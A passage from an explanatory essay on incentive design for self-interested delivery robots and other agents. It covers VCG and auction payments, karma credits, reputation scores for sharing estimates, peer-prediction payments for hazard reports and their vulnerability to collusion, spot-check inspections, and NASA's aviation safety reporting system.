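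The firms may still dislike the arrangement. With an equal split and no payments, robot A's firm would lose 12 cents, the same as with VCG payments, and robot B's would lose only 4, so neither firm does better under VCG until the organiser returns the money. The organiser cannot return it to the same two robots, since they might then bid to increase the refund. Das and colleagues share the payments from each intersection among robots that are elsewhere at the time. If robots A and B each had the higher cost half the time and got back 6 cents per encounter on average, each would lose 6 cents per encounter, compared with 8 under equal splits.

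### Whether the credit auction makes honesty pay

Corbin and colleagues use a *progressive second price auction*, which applies VCG payments to simple bids of one price and one quantity. They do not prove that honest bidding is best in their auction, but cite earlier work on this auction type. Lazar and Semret designed it for sharing network bandwidth. In *Design and Analysis of the Progressive Second Price Auction* (1998), they prove that if the other bids stay fixed, a bidder can always get within a small margin of its best result by naming its true price for the quantity it requests.

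But the other bids do not stay fixed, because the robots revise them in turn. Suppose robot B opens by offering 100 cents a unit for all the credit. Credit is never worth more than 96 cents a unit to robot A, so its best honest reply under Lazar and Semret's formula is to request none. Robot B then gets all the credit and pays nothing, because robot A requested nothing for robot B to displace. Robot A does the whole correction, at a cost of 48 cents instead of 3.

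Robot A could make this lie expensive by leaving a losing bid in place, but it would gain nothing by doing so. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, describes this as a general weakness. Bidders who are sure to lose have no reason to bid, especially if bidding takes effort, yet the winner's price depends on their bids.

Payments can fall to zero even when everyone is honest. If robot A requests 0.75 of the credit and robot B requests 0.25, each gets what it asked for, so neither displaces the other and both pay nothing. Blazek, Olson and Harris (2025), in *The Effects of Latency on a Progressive Second-Price Auction*, constructed such outcomes in simulations with 100 bidders. Their remedy is a reserve price, a minimum charge per unit. A reserve of 12 raised total payments from zero to 12,000 and hardly changed the total value to the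 bidders. With a reserve of 16, much of the resource went unsold and the total value fell by more than 60%.

A reserve price would also protect robot A. At a reserve of 20 cents a unit, buying all the credit would cost robot B 20 cents, while bidding honestly would cost it 14 (5 for a quarter of the credit and 9 from its detour). But a good reserve lies just below the price at which all the credit sells, and that price depends on costs the firms keep private. Corbin and colleagues' auction has no reserve price.

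Robot B can also lie about where it wants to go, even if it bids truthfully about credit. The system measures each correction from the control the robot says it prefers, and nobody can observe what the robot would have done alone. Suppose the true deficit is 1 and robot B, with a credit of 0.25, owes 0.75 of the correction. It then names a false goal that makes its preferred course seem more dangerous and raises the deficit to 2. If the credits stay the same, robot B owes 1.5, but 1 of this only brings it back to the course it actually wanted. Its real correction falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and robot A's rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

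### Honest reports for whole routes

Swerving settles one encounter at a time, but an organiser could instead plan all the robots' routes in advance. In *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study this kind of planning when robots may misstate their cost of delay or the value they place on arriving.

Standard VCG payments require a lot of computation here. The organiser has to find the best set of routes for all the robots, then again with each robot left out, so a fleet of 100 needs 101 solutions. No known method finds even one of them quickly in every large case. Approximate solutions usually remove the incentive to report costs honestly, because a robot may be able to steer the search towards a route it prefers by misstating its costs.

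Friedrich and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the list of candidate plans before looking at the robots' costs. Their fastest method draws 100 random priority orders. For each order, it plans the robots' routes one by one, with each robot avoiding those ahead of it. It then picks the resulting plan with the highest total stated welfare. The robots' stated costs don't affect which plans are on the list, and payments calculated from that list make honesty each robot's best choice. The method scaled to far larger groups than the exact method did, and it gave the robots better results than a single random order, which the researchers used to represent first-come priority.

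In one test with 1,810 robots, most payments were zero or very small. This is encouraging for operators, though the method may charge less than standard VCG would. It bases each robot's payment on how the others would fare if that robot's costs did not count, while leaving its route in place.

The proof does not cover false goals. Friedrich and colleagues assume that no robot would misstate its goal, since a route to the wrong place is worthless. But a robot could name a goal slightly beyond its real one and still pass through the right place, and this could change the candidate plans, which depend on the stated goals. Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, avoid the issue by treating goals as public and only the cost per step as private. They state that honesty is optimal in their scheme but give no proof.

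Auctions at each crossing need less computation, but the results showing that robots will bid honestly apply in fewer situations. Das and colleagues assume that robots care only about their next move. *SOCIALMAPF* (2022) says that robots can't gain by bidding strategically in its auction, but Friedrich and colleagues point out that its analysis makes the same assumption. A robot that looks further ahead might bid less than its true value at one crossing if winning would only bring it sooner to a jam at the next.

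All these payments also need an organiser that both firms trust. Rothkopf gives an example in which the two highest bids are 15 and 10 dollars, and the organiser invents a bid of 14 to charge the winner 4 dollars more. Bidders can cheat too, by agreeing among themselves to bid low or by bidding under several names. Honest bidders may not have enough money to bid what the right of way is worth to them. A firm may also not want to tell an organiser its true costs if rivals or customers could learn them. In 2007 Rothkopf knew of no general VCG process in real commerce, apart from simple auctions.

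### Credits that robots earn by giving way

*Karma* systems replace money with credits that agents cannot trade. In *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues, 2026), two robots that are about to collide each calculate

cost of its own detour + 0.5 × its karma,

and the one with the lower total gives way. It then gains karma equal to the cost of its detour, and the other loses the same amount. A robot that has often given way therefore becomes more likely to keep its course.

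In simulated warehouses, delivery times averaged about the same as under rules that ignored the past, but varied less from one delivery to the next. The robots were cooperative and reported their costs truthfully. Riehl and colleagues suggest that karma can encourage cooperation among self-interested agents too, but they did not test whether such agents would gain by lying.

A simple calculation suggests that robots would gain by exaggerating their costs. Suppose robots A and B meet repeatedly and never reset their karma. At each meeting, one of them has to make the whole detour, which costs A 3 and B 1. Over many meetings, the rule equalises the two robots' total reported costs. If both are honest, B gives way in six of every eight meetings, and each robot loses 6 over those eight. If B claims that its detour costs 5, it gives way in only three of every eight, so it loses 3 and A loses 15.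 The lie makes B less likely to give way and earns it more karma when it does.

Riehl and colleagues measure a detour by the number of extra time steps it takes. Other robots could check this number from a map if they knew where robot B was going, but they could not check how much its customer minded waiting.

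## Reputation as a reward for sharing observations

A reputation score can reward a robot for sharing its observations, as karma credits reward it for giving way, and it requires no payments or organiser. The main danger is free riding rather than lying, because sending an observation uses some of the sender's resources.

*Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed, 2014) models this problem as a network of learning agents. They all estimate the same unknown quantity, such as how slippery the pavements are today, but each tries to minimize only its own error and resource use.

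### Why learners keep their estimates to themselves

At each time step, an agent goes through four stages:

1. *Measure.* It takes a noisy measurement and adjusts its estimate slightly to fit.
2. *Meet.* It meets at most one of its neighbours, at random.
3. *Choose.* Both agents decide at the same moment whether to send their current estimate. Sending costs *c*.
4. *Combine.* An agent that receives an estimate averages it with its own.

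The benefit of receiving an estimate, *b*, is the resulting fall in the agent's expected squared error. Averaging two independent estimates of equal quality halves this error, so if each agent's error is 8, *b* is 4.

Sending an estimate does not improve the sender's own accuracy, so in a single meeting both agents withhold their estimates even when *b* exceeds *c* for both, as in the reporting game between robots A and B. Repeated meetings do not change this if the agents ignore history, because neither has reason to expect its choice today to affect what its partner does tomorrow.

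Unlike in the reporting game, sharing becomes less valuable over time, because another estimate adds less as the agents' own estimates improve. Once the squared error in the example falls below 2, a received estimate is worth less than 1. If sending one lowers the sender's payoff by 1, both agents are then better off silent. *Reputation Design for Adaptive Networks with Selfish Agents* (Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed, 2013), an earlier version of the work, points out that conventional reputation schemes ignore this decline.

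### The score and the sharing condition

Each agent keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every neighbour and updates it after each meeting:

new score = *r* × old score + (1 − *r*) × *a*,

where *a* is 1 if the neighbour shared and 0 if it withheld. The score is roughly the fraction of recent meetings at which the neighbour shared, and *r* sets how far back "recent" goes. An *r* of 0.95 corresponds to a memory of about 20 meetings, and an *r* of 0.5 to about two. The score cannot fall below a small floor, which is 0.1 in the simulations. Without the floor, a long silence would bring the score so close to zero that the two agents might never share again.

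An agent predicts its partner's behaviour by multiplying two scores:

chance that B shares = B's score with A × A's score with B.

If the two scores are 0.8 and 0.5, robot A expects robot B to share 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). The first score reflects B's habits, and the second reflects B's likely reluctance to help a robot that rarely helps it. A can raise the second score by sharing.

To decide, robot A compares sharing at every future meeting with withholding at every one. After *n* meetings, its score with B would be higher by 1 − *rⁿ* if it had shared. If *s* is B's score with A, this raises the chance that B shares by *s*(1 − *rⁿ*). Adding up the future benefits and costs, with the weight *d* on each next round as in the reporting game, makes sharing A's best response when

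*b*/*c* > (1 − *dr*) / (*d*(1 − *r*)*s*).

With the simulations' values of *d* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.95, the benefit has to exceed 1.2 times the cost if the partner has a perfect score, and 12 times the cost if the partner's score is at the floor. Agents need more patience when the memory is long, because good behaviour takes many meetings to show up in the score. If *d* were 0.9, the benefit would have to exceed 3.2 times the cost even if the partner had a perfect score. As the memory gets shorter, the condition for a partner with a perfect score approaches *d* > *c*/*b*, the same condition under which reporting was sustained in the earlier game.

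Robot A's own score does not appear in the condition, so a robot with a bad record has as much reason to share as one with a good record. Sharing gives it a way to improve its record.

An agent has to decide whether to share before it sees its partner's estimate, so it must guess the benefit *b*. Yu and colleagues have it assume the best case, in which the partner's estimate cancels its own error completely. If the two errors are independent and equal in size, this guess is twice the real benefit, so agents will sometimes share when doing so leaves them worse off.

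### Withholding twice and recovering

Suppose *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *d* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.5, and both robots start with a score of 1. A robot then shares only if its partner's score is above 0.255. Robot A's operator switches off its transmissions for the first two meetings to save money, then lets it follow the rule.

| Meeting | A's score with B | A's choice | B's score with A | B's choice | A gets | B gets |
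|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | Withhold | 1.00 | Share | 4 | −1 |
| **2** | 0.50 | Withhold | 1.00 | Share | 4 | −1 |
| **3** | 0.25 | Share | 1.00 | Withhold | −1 | 4 |
| **4** | 0.63 | Share | 0.50 | Share | 3 | 3 |
| **5** | 0.81 | Share | 0.75 | Share | 3 | 3 |

By the third meeting, robot A's score has fallen just below the threshold, and robot B stops sharing. Robot A shares anyway and gets nothing back, but sharing lifts its score to 0.63, so robot B resumes at the fourth meeting. Over the first three meetings, robot A gets 7 instead of the 9 it would have got by sharing throughout, and robot B, which did nothing wrong, gets only 2.

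Robot A has to make amends soon. If it also stays silent at the third and fourth meetings, robot B's retaliation lowers B's own score to 0.25, and then neither robot has a reason to share. Both scores fall to the minimum, and the robots start sharing again only if the benefit rises above about ten times the cost. This could happen if the weather changes and makes both robots' estimates badly wrong.

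The punishment is also easy to avoid. If robot A withholds at every second meeting, its score eventually alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, and robot B never stops sharing. Robot A then averages 3.5 per meeting instead of 3, while robot B averages 1. With the longer memory used in the simulations and the same benefit and cost, robot A could withhold 24 times in a row before losing access, or share at only every third meeting indefinitely.

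These tricks work because the condition describes a best response only for an agent that expects to keep repeating its present choice. Yu and colleagues assume that every agent has this limited foresight. An agent that plans even two meetings ahead could do better by free riding part of the time.

### Simulations at low and high cost

In the main simulation, 20 agents in a sparse network all estimated the same list of ten numbers. Yu and colleagues compared the protocol with two fixed rules, always sharing and never sharing. They judged each by its public cost, which combines all the agents' errors and sending costs.

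With a sending cost of 0.0001, the protocol did about as well as always sharing, which was the better of the two rules at that cost. At the high cost, it ended up level with never sharing, which was then the better rule. *Multi-Objective Learning over Adaptive Networks* (Yu, 2017), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, gives the high cost as 0.5.

The sharing condition explains both results. At the low cost, a predicted benefit of 0.0012 is enough to justify sharing even with a partner at the floor. At the high cost, sharing with a perfect partner requires a predicted benefit of 0.6. Yu plots the long-run average predicted benefit on a scale from about 0.006 to 0.063, which lies between these two thresholds. Agents therefore keep sharing at the low cost, but at the high cost they share only early on, if at all, while their errors are still large.

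The protocol did slightly worse at costs between 0.01 and 0.1, around the point where agents stop sharing. When agents had to estimate their own errors from the data, as real agents would, the range where it did worse widened to between 0.0001 and 0.1.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the probability that an agent shares is at most a constant divided by *c*, the cost of a message. Each agent's expected messaging cost therefore stays below a fixed limit, however large *c* is. If agents always share, that cost grows in proportion to *c*, so the self-interested network has the lower public cost once *c* is large enough.

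Sharing only when necessary has a drawback for safety information. An agent shares to keep its access to others' estimates, and the agents with the smallest errors need that access least. Other things being equal, the best-informed agents therefore stop sharing first. A robot that has worked in a district for months might stop reporting just when its knowledge would be most useful to a newcomer.

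In *Decision-making of Autonomous Agents in Networks with Adversaries*, Ntemos reaches a related result for two agents that observe a changing situation and punish each other for not sharing their observations. The agents can keep sharing if there is no final meeting, but only while their beliefs about the situation fall within certain ranges.

Another of Yu's simulations is closer to hazard detection. Fifteen radios borrowed a frequency when its licensed owner was not transmitting, and they caused interference if they wrongly concluded it was free. The owner stopped transmitting and later started again, so the radios had to revise their estimates. With the sending cost set to one millionth, radios that used the protocol estimated the owner's signal more accurately than selfish radios without it.

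### Repeated meetings and lasting names

The sharing condition assumes that robot A will meet robot B at every step, but the agents in the simulations met at random. If 20 agents paired off at random, any two of them would meet about once in 19 steps. With the same *d* and *r*, accounting for this raises the required benefit from 1.2 to 4.8 times the cost, even for a partner with a perfect score.

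The scores also depend on agents keeping the same identity. Every agent in the simulations started with a score of 1, so a robot could withhold twice, come back under a new name and collect two more estimates. A low starting score would remove this gain, but honest newcomers would have to share for a while without getting anything back.

A robot's score with one neighbour has no effect on its score with another. In *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents*, Xu, Song and van der Schaar (2013) instead give each agent a single rating that all its neighbours can see. A tamper-proof module in each agent records whether the agent has shared as recommended and sends its rating to the neighbours, so they need not rely on second-hand opinions. Such ratings can sustain a given pattern of sharing if and only if, for every agent, *d* times its total benefit is at least its total cost.

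Withholding is riskier under a common rating than under tit-for-tat. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, four agents form a ring. If each spends half a unit of effort on sharing with each of its two neighbours, their formula gives each agent a benefit of 2 for 1 unit of effort. An agent with a bad rating loses both neighbours' information, so sharing lasts if *d* is at least 0.5. Under tit-for-tat, an agent that stops sharing with one neighbour saves 0.5 and loses only 0.67, because the other neighbour's information partly replaces what it lost, so *d* must be at least 0.75.

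Ratings cannot make an agent accept a permanent loss. If three agents can communicate only through a fourth, the highest total welfare requires the central agent to give more than it receives. A self-interested central agent would quit, and the other three would then receive nothing and quit too. Xu and colleagues' protocol requires the central agent to give less and the others to give more. This keeps all four participating, though the maximum total welfare is 3.6% higher than the protocol achieves.

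Newcomers are a problem here too, because existing agents have no reason to share with them until the modules recalculate the recommendations and reset everyone's rating. But frequent resets also erase the records that make good conduct worthwhile. In a simulated network that started with 50 agents and kept growing, the best reset probability was about 4% per period. At that rate, the best possible total was 18% above the actual one, compared with 35% when resets were much rarer and 41% when they were much more frequent.

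### Telling silence and falsehood from good conduct

In the model by Yu and colleagues, every agent always has an estimate to send, so a missing message can only mean that the agent withheld it. With hazard reports, silence may also mean that there was no hazard. Robots could report on every street they pass, including those where they found nothing, so that others could tell when a report was withheld. Sharing would then use more resources, and a robot could earn a good score by carelessly reporting streets as clear.

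Messages also get lost, so permanent punishment, like the harsh rule in the reporting game, would end all sharing. With only two ratings, good and bad, Xu and colleagues' best rule restores a good rating after one period of compliance and withdraws it after only some recorded lapses. If the benefit is 4, the cost is 1 and *d* is 0.99, it withdraws the rating after about one in four. In their simulations with a 10% error rate, the best possible total was only 2% to 5% higher than the actual total.

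Neither scheme checks what a message contains, which is their most serious gap. A made-up estimate earns the same score as a careful one and may be easier to produce. Ntemos extends the protocol to networks in which some agents deliberately send false estimates. Each agent keeps a second estimate based only on its own measurements, and treats a message as false if it differs too much from that estimate. It also divides each neighbour's reputation into the probabilities that the neighbour is honest, selfish or malicious. In the experiments, agents still estimated the unknown quantity well.

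That check works because all the agents measure the same thing. Robot B can compare a report about today's general slipperiness with its own experience, but it has no measurements of a pothole in a street it has never visited. Lies small enough to stay within the allowed difference would go undetected in either case.

### Trust without messages or names

*In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, *emergent trust learning*, that uses no messages or identities. An agent infers how much to trust others from what they leave behind.

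The main test is a tower with one agent on each of four floors. A platform with four units of food starts at the top and moves down, and each agent can take zero, one or two units. All four survive if each takes one. Agents earn rewards only for what they eat, with a penalty for starving. They move to random floors after every round. An agent cannot tell who was above it, but it can see how much food is left.

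Each agent turns such observations into a trust value between −1 and 1:

new trust = old trust + *α* × support + *γ* × (long-run trust − old trust) − *β* × dissatisfaction.

Support measures how favourable the latest outcome was, and dissatisfaction measures harm or unfairness. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set how strongly the agent reacts to each term. The agent mostly repeats what has worked when trust is high and the situation is stable, but experiments more and protects itself when trust is low.

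The success rate in the tower stayed above 90%, while two standard learning methods never reached stable cooperation. But the rate was high from the start, and Chen and colleagues suggest that favourable starting conditions may have helped. In a second, more convincing test, they forced all the agents to take two units for the first 200 episodes, which kept the success rate near zero. Once the agents could choose for themselves, the rate rose above 90% after about 3,000 episodes.

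The method also reduced conflicts and left more resources in a simulated harvesting game. In a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, it had the highest share of games with a good average payoff, even though some opponents cooperated at first and then defected. Each game kept the same opponent for 500 rounds, so the tournament did not test trust among strangers.

This method would not warn robot B about a pothole. Agents can notice when another agent has taken too much food because less is left for them, but a robot that doesn't report a pothole leaves no such evidence. Robot B's trust could fall only after it hit the pothole, and it could not use a single trust number to locate the next one. The method is better suited to encouraging restraint in the use of something that others can see running out. For example, it might discourage drone companies from reserving too much airspace over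 Dallas, since each company can see how much its rivals have left free.

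## Paying for honest hazard reports and protecting those who make them

If robot B obeys a false warning about a pothole on Mill Street, it never learns that the warning was false, so the lie doesn't lower the sender's reputation score. But several robots can see the same pothole, unlike the burden of a detour, which only the robot taking it knows. If another robot has also used Mill Street, an organiser such as the city can compare the two reports and pay each robot based on the comparison, a method called *peer prediction*. American aviation programmes also collect reports that they mostly cannot check, but they protect the people who send them instead of paying them.

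### Paying two robots to agree

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that their method scores a report by how well it predicts a randomly chosen peer's report, and that honesty can be an equilibrium even if nobody ever learns the truth. The two observations have to be linked, so that seeing a pothole gives a robot more reason to think its peer saw one. If the peer was on a different street, the robot's score does not depend on what it saw, and it may as well send the same report every time.

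Suppose a street has a hazard 10% of the time. Each robot's sensors detect a hazard with probability 0.6 and give a false alarm with probability 0.05. Two robots use the street separately, and each privately tells the organiser "hazard" or "clear". The organiser pays each robot 1 if the reports match and nothing if they differ.

A robot's sensors show a hazard on 10.5% of trips (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05). Both robots' sensors show one on 3.825% of trips (0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.05²). A robot that has seen a hazard therefore expects an honest peer to report one with probability 0.03825/0.105, or about 36%. It expects to earn more by reporting "clear", so this payment discourages the warnings the organiser wants.

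*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) shows that flat payments work when an agent's own observation is also its peer's most likely observation, as when two people measure the temperature at the same place and time. For this condition to hold in the hazard example, the sensors would have to detect at least 77% of hazards.

The ESP Game, an online game that paired strangers to label images, had the same weakness. Players scored when they typed the same word, and every match earned the same number of points. Jurca and Faltings (2009) point out in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* that this favoured easy labels such as "painting" over informative ones such as "Picasso". Google's version of the game gave more points for rarer words.

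### Paying more for rarer reports

Faltings and colleagues do much the same with their *Peer Truth Serum*. When two reports match, the organiser pays 1 divided by that report's usual frequency. In the example, honest robots report "hazard" 10.5% of the time and "clear" 89.5% of the time, so a match on "hazard" pays 1/0.105, or 9.52, and a match on "clear" pays 1/0.895, or 1.12.

The table gives a robot's expected payment when its peer is honest:

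| What the robot saw | What it reports | Flat payment | Payment divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | "Hazard" | 0.36 | 3.47 |
| **Hazard** | "Clear" | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| **Clear** | "Clear" | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| **Clear** | "Hazard" | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Reporting honestly is now the robot's best choice whatever it saw, and earns it 1.29 a round on average. A robot that reports without looking earns exactly 1, whichever report it sends. The organiser can subtract 1 from every payment, so guessing earns nothing, and scale up the remainder until it covers the cost of looking.

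The organiser needs only a rough estimate of how often robots report "hazard". In this example, honesty remains the best choice if the estimate is anywhere between 7.5% and 36%. But a sudden change in conditions can make lying more rewarding. If half the streets have hazards on an icy night and the organiser still uses 10.5%, a robot that has seen a clear street would expect 2.03 for saying "hazard" and only 0.88 for telling the truth.

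Faltings and colleagues call this kind of lie "helpful" because it moves the published frequency of hazards towards the true one. The term makes sense for someone who wants to know how many of a city's streets are icy, but the lie does not help robot B, which needs to know whether Mill Street is icy.

The figures in the table are averages, but an operator may care about more than the average. A robot that truthfully reports a hazard gets 9.52 about a third of the time and nothing otherwise, while saying "clear" would earn it a small payment nearly two times in three. If the operator receives a bonus for earning something on most trips, it does better when its robot says "clear" despite the hazard. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which honesty gives at least as good a chance as any lie of reaching any given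 score. The paper finds that no existing method naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and presents one that does when there are only two possible observations.

### How two robots can cheat the organiser

If both robots always report "hazard", their reports always match and each robot earns 9.52 a round, more than seven times what it would earn by reporting honestly. Neither gains by stopping if the other continues, so this is also an equilibrium. Anyone who believed the reports would avoid every street in the city.

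The organiser can respond by updating the frequencies. As false warnings accumulate, the payment for a match on "hazard" falls, and honesty pays more once "hazard" makes up over 78% of reports. But the robots can switch to another rule, such as saying "hazard" on streets whose names have an even number of letters and "clear" on the rest. Once the organiser has updated the frequencies to match, perfect agreement earns an average of 2 a round, still well above 1.29, whatever share of streets the rule labels "hazard".

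Robots might also settle on always reporting "clear" without colluding. If both do this, each earns 1.12 and avoids the cost of looking. When looking costs more than 0.17, both firms are better off than if both robots were honest.

Faltings and colleagues assume that agents do not collude and take part only once, but two fleets that work the same streets every day interact repeatedly and may collude. Other payment formulas share this problem. Jurca and Faltings show that if there are two possible reports and the organiser compares each with only one other, any payments that make honesty an equilibrium also make it an equilibrium for every agent to always send the same report. At least one of these constant reports pays more than honesty.

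### Comparing four reports instead of two

Jurca and Faltings use more peers to make perfect agreement unprofitable. Honest reports often differ because observers make mistakes, so a unanimous group may be colluding. Their design needs at least four reports on the same place, and it pays a robot when all but one of the other reports match its own.

Applied to the hazard example, with payments scaled so that a lie costs the liar at least 1 on average, their formula gives:

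| Robot's own report | No peer says "hazard" | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Clear"** | 0 | 9.29 | 0 | A token amount |
| **"Hazard"** | A token amount | 0 | 12.27 | 0 |

A robot that has seen a hazard can expect to be paid 3.07 for reporting it and 2.07 for reporting a clear street. A robot that has seen a clear street can expect 1.32 for reporting that and 0.32 for a false warning. Honest robots are paid 1.50 on average.

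If all four robots say "hazard" every time, they get nothing, and any one of them can earn the token amount by switching to "clear". The same reasoning rules out always saying "clear". Honest reporting is the only equilibrium in which all four follow the same fixed rule.

Robots that follow different rules can still beat the scheme. Three can say "hazard" while the fourth says "clear", which pays the three 12.27 each and the fourth almost nothing. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payments can rule out every such arrangement if the robots agree on roles in advance. They aim instead to ensure that at least one member of the group would do better if everyone were honest, and so might refuse to join. But robots that meet every day can take turns being the one that says "clear", and would then average 9.2 each.

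One honest robot among the four does not solve the problem. It usually reports "clear", so three colluders that always report "hazard" each earn about 11 a round. Jurca and Faltings write that honesty would be the only equilibrium for the three colluders in this case, but the payments in the table contradict this.

If robots can discuss their reports after seeing the street and before submitting them, no payments can make honesty strictly the best choice. A robot that already knows the others' reports will be paid the same for a given answer whatever it saw.

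### How large a group of liars the payments can withstand

Other payment schemes make honesty a robot's best choice regardless of what a limited number of colluding robots report, provided the rest are honest. Jurca and Faltings computed such payments for 5,000 randomly generated cases with 5 to 25 reports each. Protecting against collusion added almost nothing to the cost when less than a third of the robots colluded. Above a third, the cost rose exponentially, and they proved that no such payments exist once more than half collude.

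A firm that runs several robots is a harder case, because it cares only about their combined earnings. Jurca and Faltings prove that payments can be designed to make such a firm report the correct number of hazard sightings even if it controls all the robots but one, as long as that one reports honestly and independently. But these payments can be very high, and the cost again rises exponentially once the firm controls more than half of the reports. When only two firms serve an area, one of them will usually control more than half. If the two firms collude and can pay each other, no payments will work, because there are no honest reports to compare theirs with.

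### Sending an inspector to a few streets

An inspector whom the organiser trusts can break these agreements. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies a scheme in which the organiser checks a random share of reports against the inspector's and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Each agent's payment then depends only on its own report and the inspector's, so agents gain nothing by coordinating.

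Paying robots whenever they match the inspector would give them little reason to look. In the hazard example, a robot that always says "clear" is right 90% of the time, and one that looks and reports honestly is right 91.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by luck, which they measure by comparing the robot's report on one street with the inspector's finding on another. The robot that always says "clear" then earns nothing on average, while the honest one earns 0.099 for each report checked. If a match is worth a dollar and looking costs a cent, the organiser has to check about 10% of reports to make looking worthwhile.

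Gao and colleagues also prove that paying for agreement between peers when there is no inspection does not reduce the number of inspections needed, for all the suitable methods they knew of. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that their theorem assumes its conclusion, since it covers only methods under which agents already prefer to coordinate on something worthless. But it accepts that their criticism of peer payments could still be strong, because worthless signals that everyone can see are common in practice. The street-name rule uses such a signal and pays 2, while honesty pays 1.29.

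Experiments with people have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. They also report that random checks worked well over three years in a large university class, where students graded one another's work and teaching assistants checked some of the grades.

Hazard reports are harder to check than student essays because a puddle may dry or a parked van may leave before the inspector arrives. The organiser could aim its few inspections at the reports that would benefit the reporter most if false. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) does something similar for agents that describe their own abilities. Above a certain threshold, the more ability an agent claims, the more likely it is to be audited. For hazard reports, this would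 mean inspecting more of the warnings about streets that a rival is about to use.

### When a lie is worth more than the payment

The amounts so far are enough only if robots gain nothing from a lie except a different payment. If robot A can win a $3 order by sending robot B on a detour, the payments have to make lying cost at least $3. In the four-robot scheme, this raises the average payment to $4.51 a report, or about $18 a street. The organiser cannot tell which robots are tempted to lie on which streets, so it has to pay this much on all of them. It could recover the money by charging each robot a fixed fee, but only if firms would still join. A firm that could shut down a rival's whole fleet on a busy evening would need a much larger incentive to be honest.

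Fines can deter lies at less expense, but they also fall on honest robots. Suppose an inspector checks 10% of warnings and the organiser fines a robot for each one found to be false. To deter a lie worth $3, the fine has to be about $31. But 43% of honest robots' warnings in this example are false alarms, so an honest robot would expect to lose $1.35 each time it warned others, and would do better to say "clear". A fine of $33 combined with a payment of $25 for each warning the inspector confirms would correct this. Setting these amounts requires good estimates of how often sensors fail and how much a lie is worth, and firms would not willingly reveal the second.

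### Protecting pilots who report mistakes

Fear of punishment can silence people as well. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

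The FAA began collecting voluntary reports in 1975 and promised not to use them against those who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation were wary of giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. So the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let ASRS staff hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

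NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff handle a report:

1. *Screen.* Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a continuing danger, they can send an alert without names to whoever is able to fix it.
2. *Clarify.* An analyst may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. *Remove identities.* NASA deletes anything that could identify the people involved. It returns the strip with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
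4. *Store.* The analysed reports that NASA selects go into a public database. NASA destroys the originals.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what reporters get in return. The FAA will not seek the reports from NASA or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

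- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached. The FAA states that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

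A pilot who has accidentally strayed from the assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it. The report cannot be used against the pilot, and it removes the penalty if the FAA finds out some other way. The pilot also has little reason to embellish, since the stamped strip proves only that a report exists and the FAA does not see what the pilot wrote. But a careless report gives the same protection as a careful one, so its accuracy depends on the pilot's professionalism.

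### Two million unverified reports

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. It says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. More than half of the February reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather.

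NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify the reports. The FAA lists several biases in them. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Some people report mainly to reduce their own culpability, although the FAA considers this increasingly rare. Many people never report incidents, because they do not know about the system or think the incident was minor.

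The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure how common a problem is or whether it is growing. For example, the number of reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. The public database also contains less than 20% of the reports received, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The reports are more useful for discovering hazards, because one accurate account is enough to show that a hazard exists.

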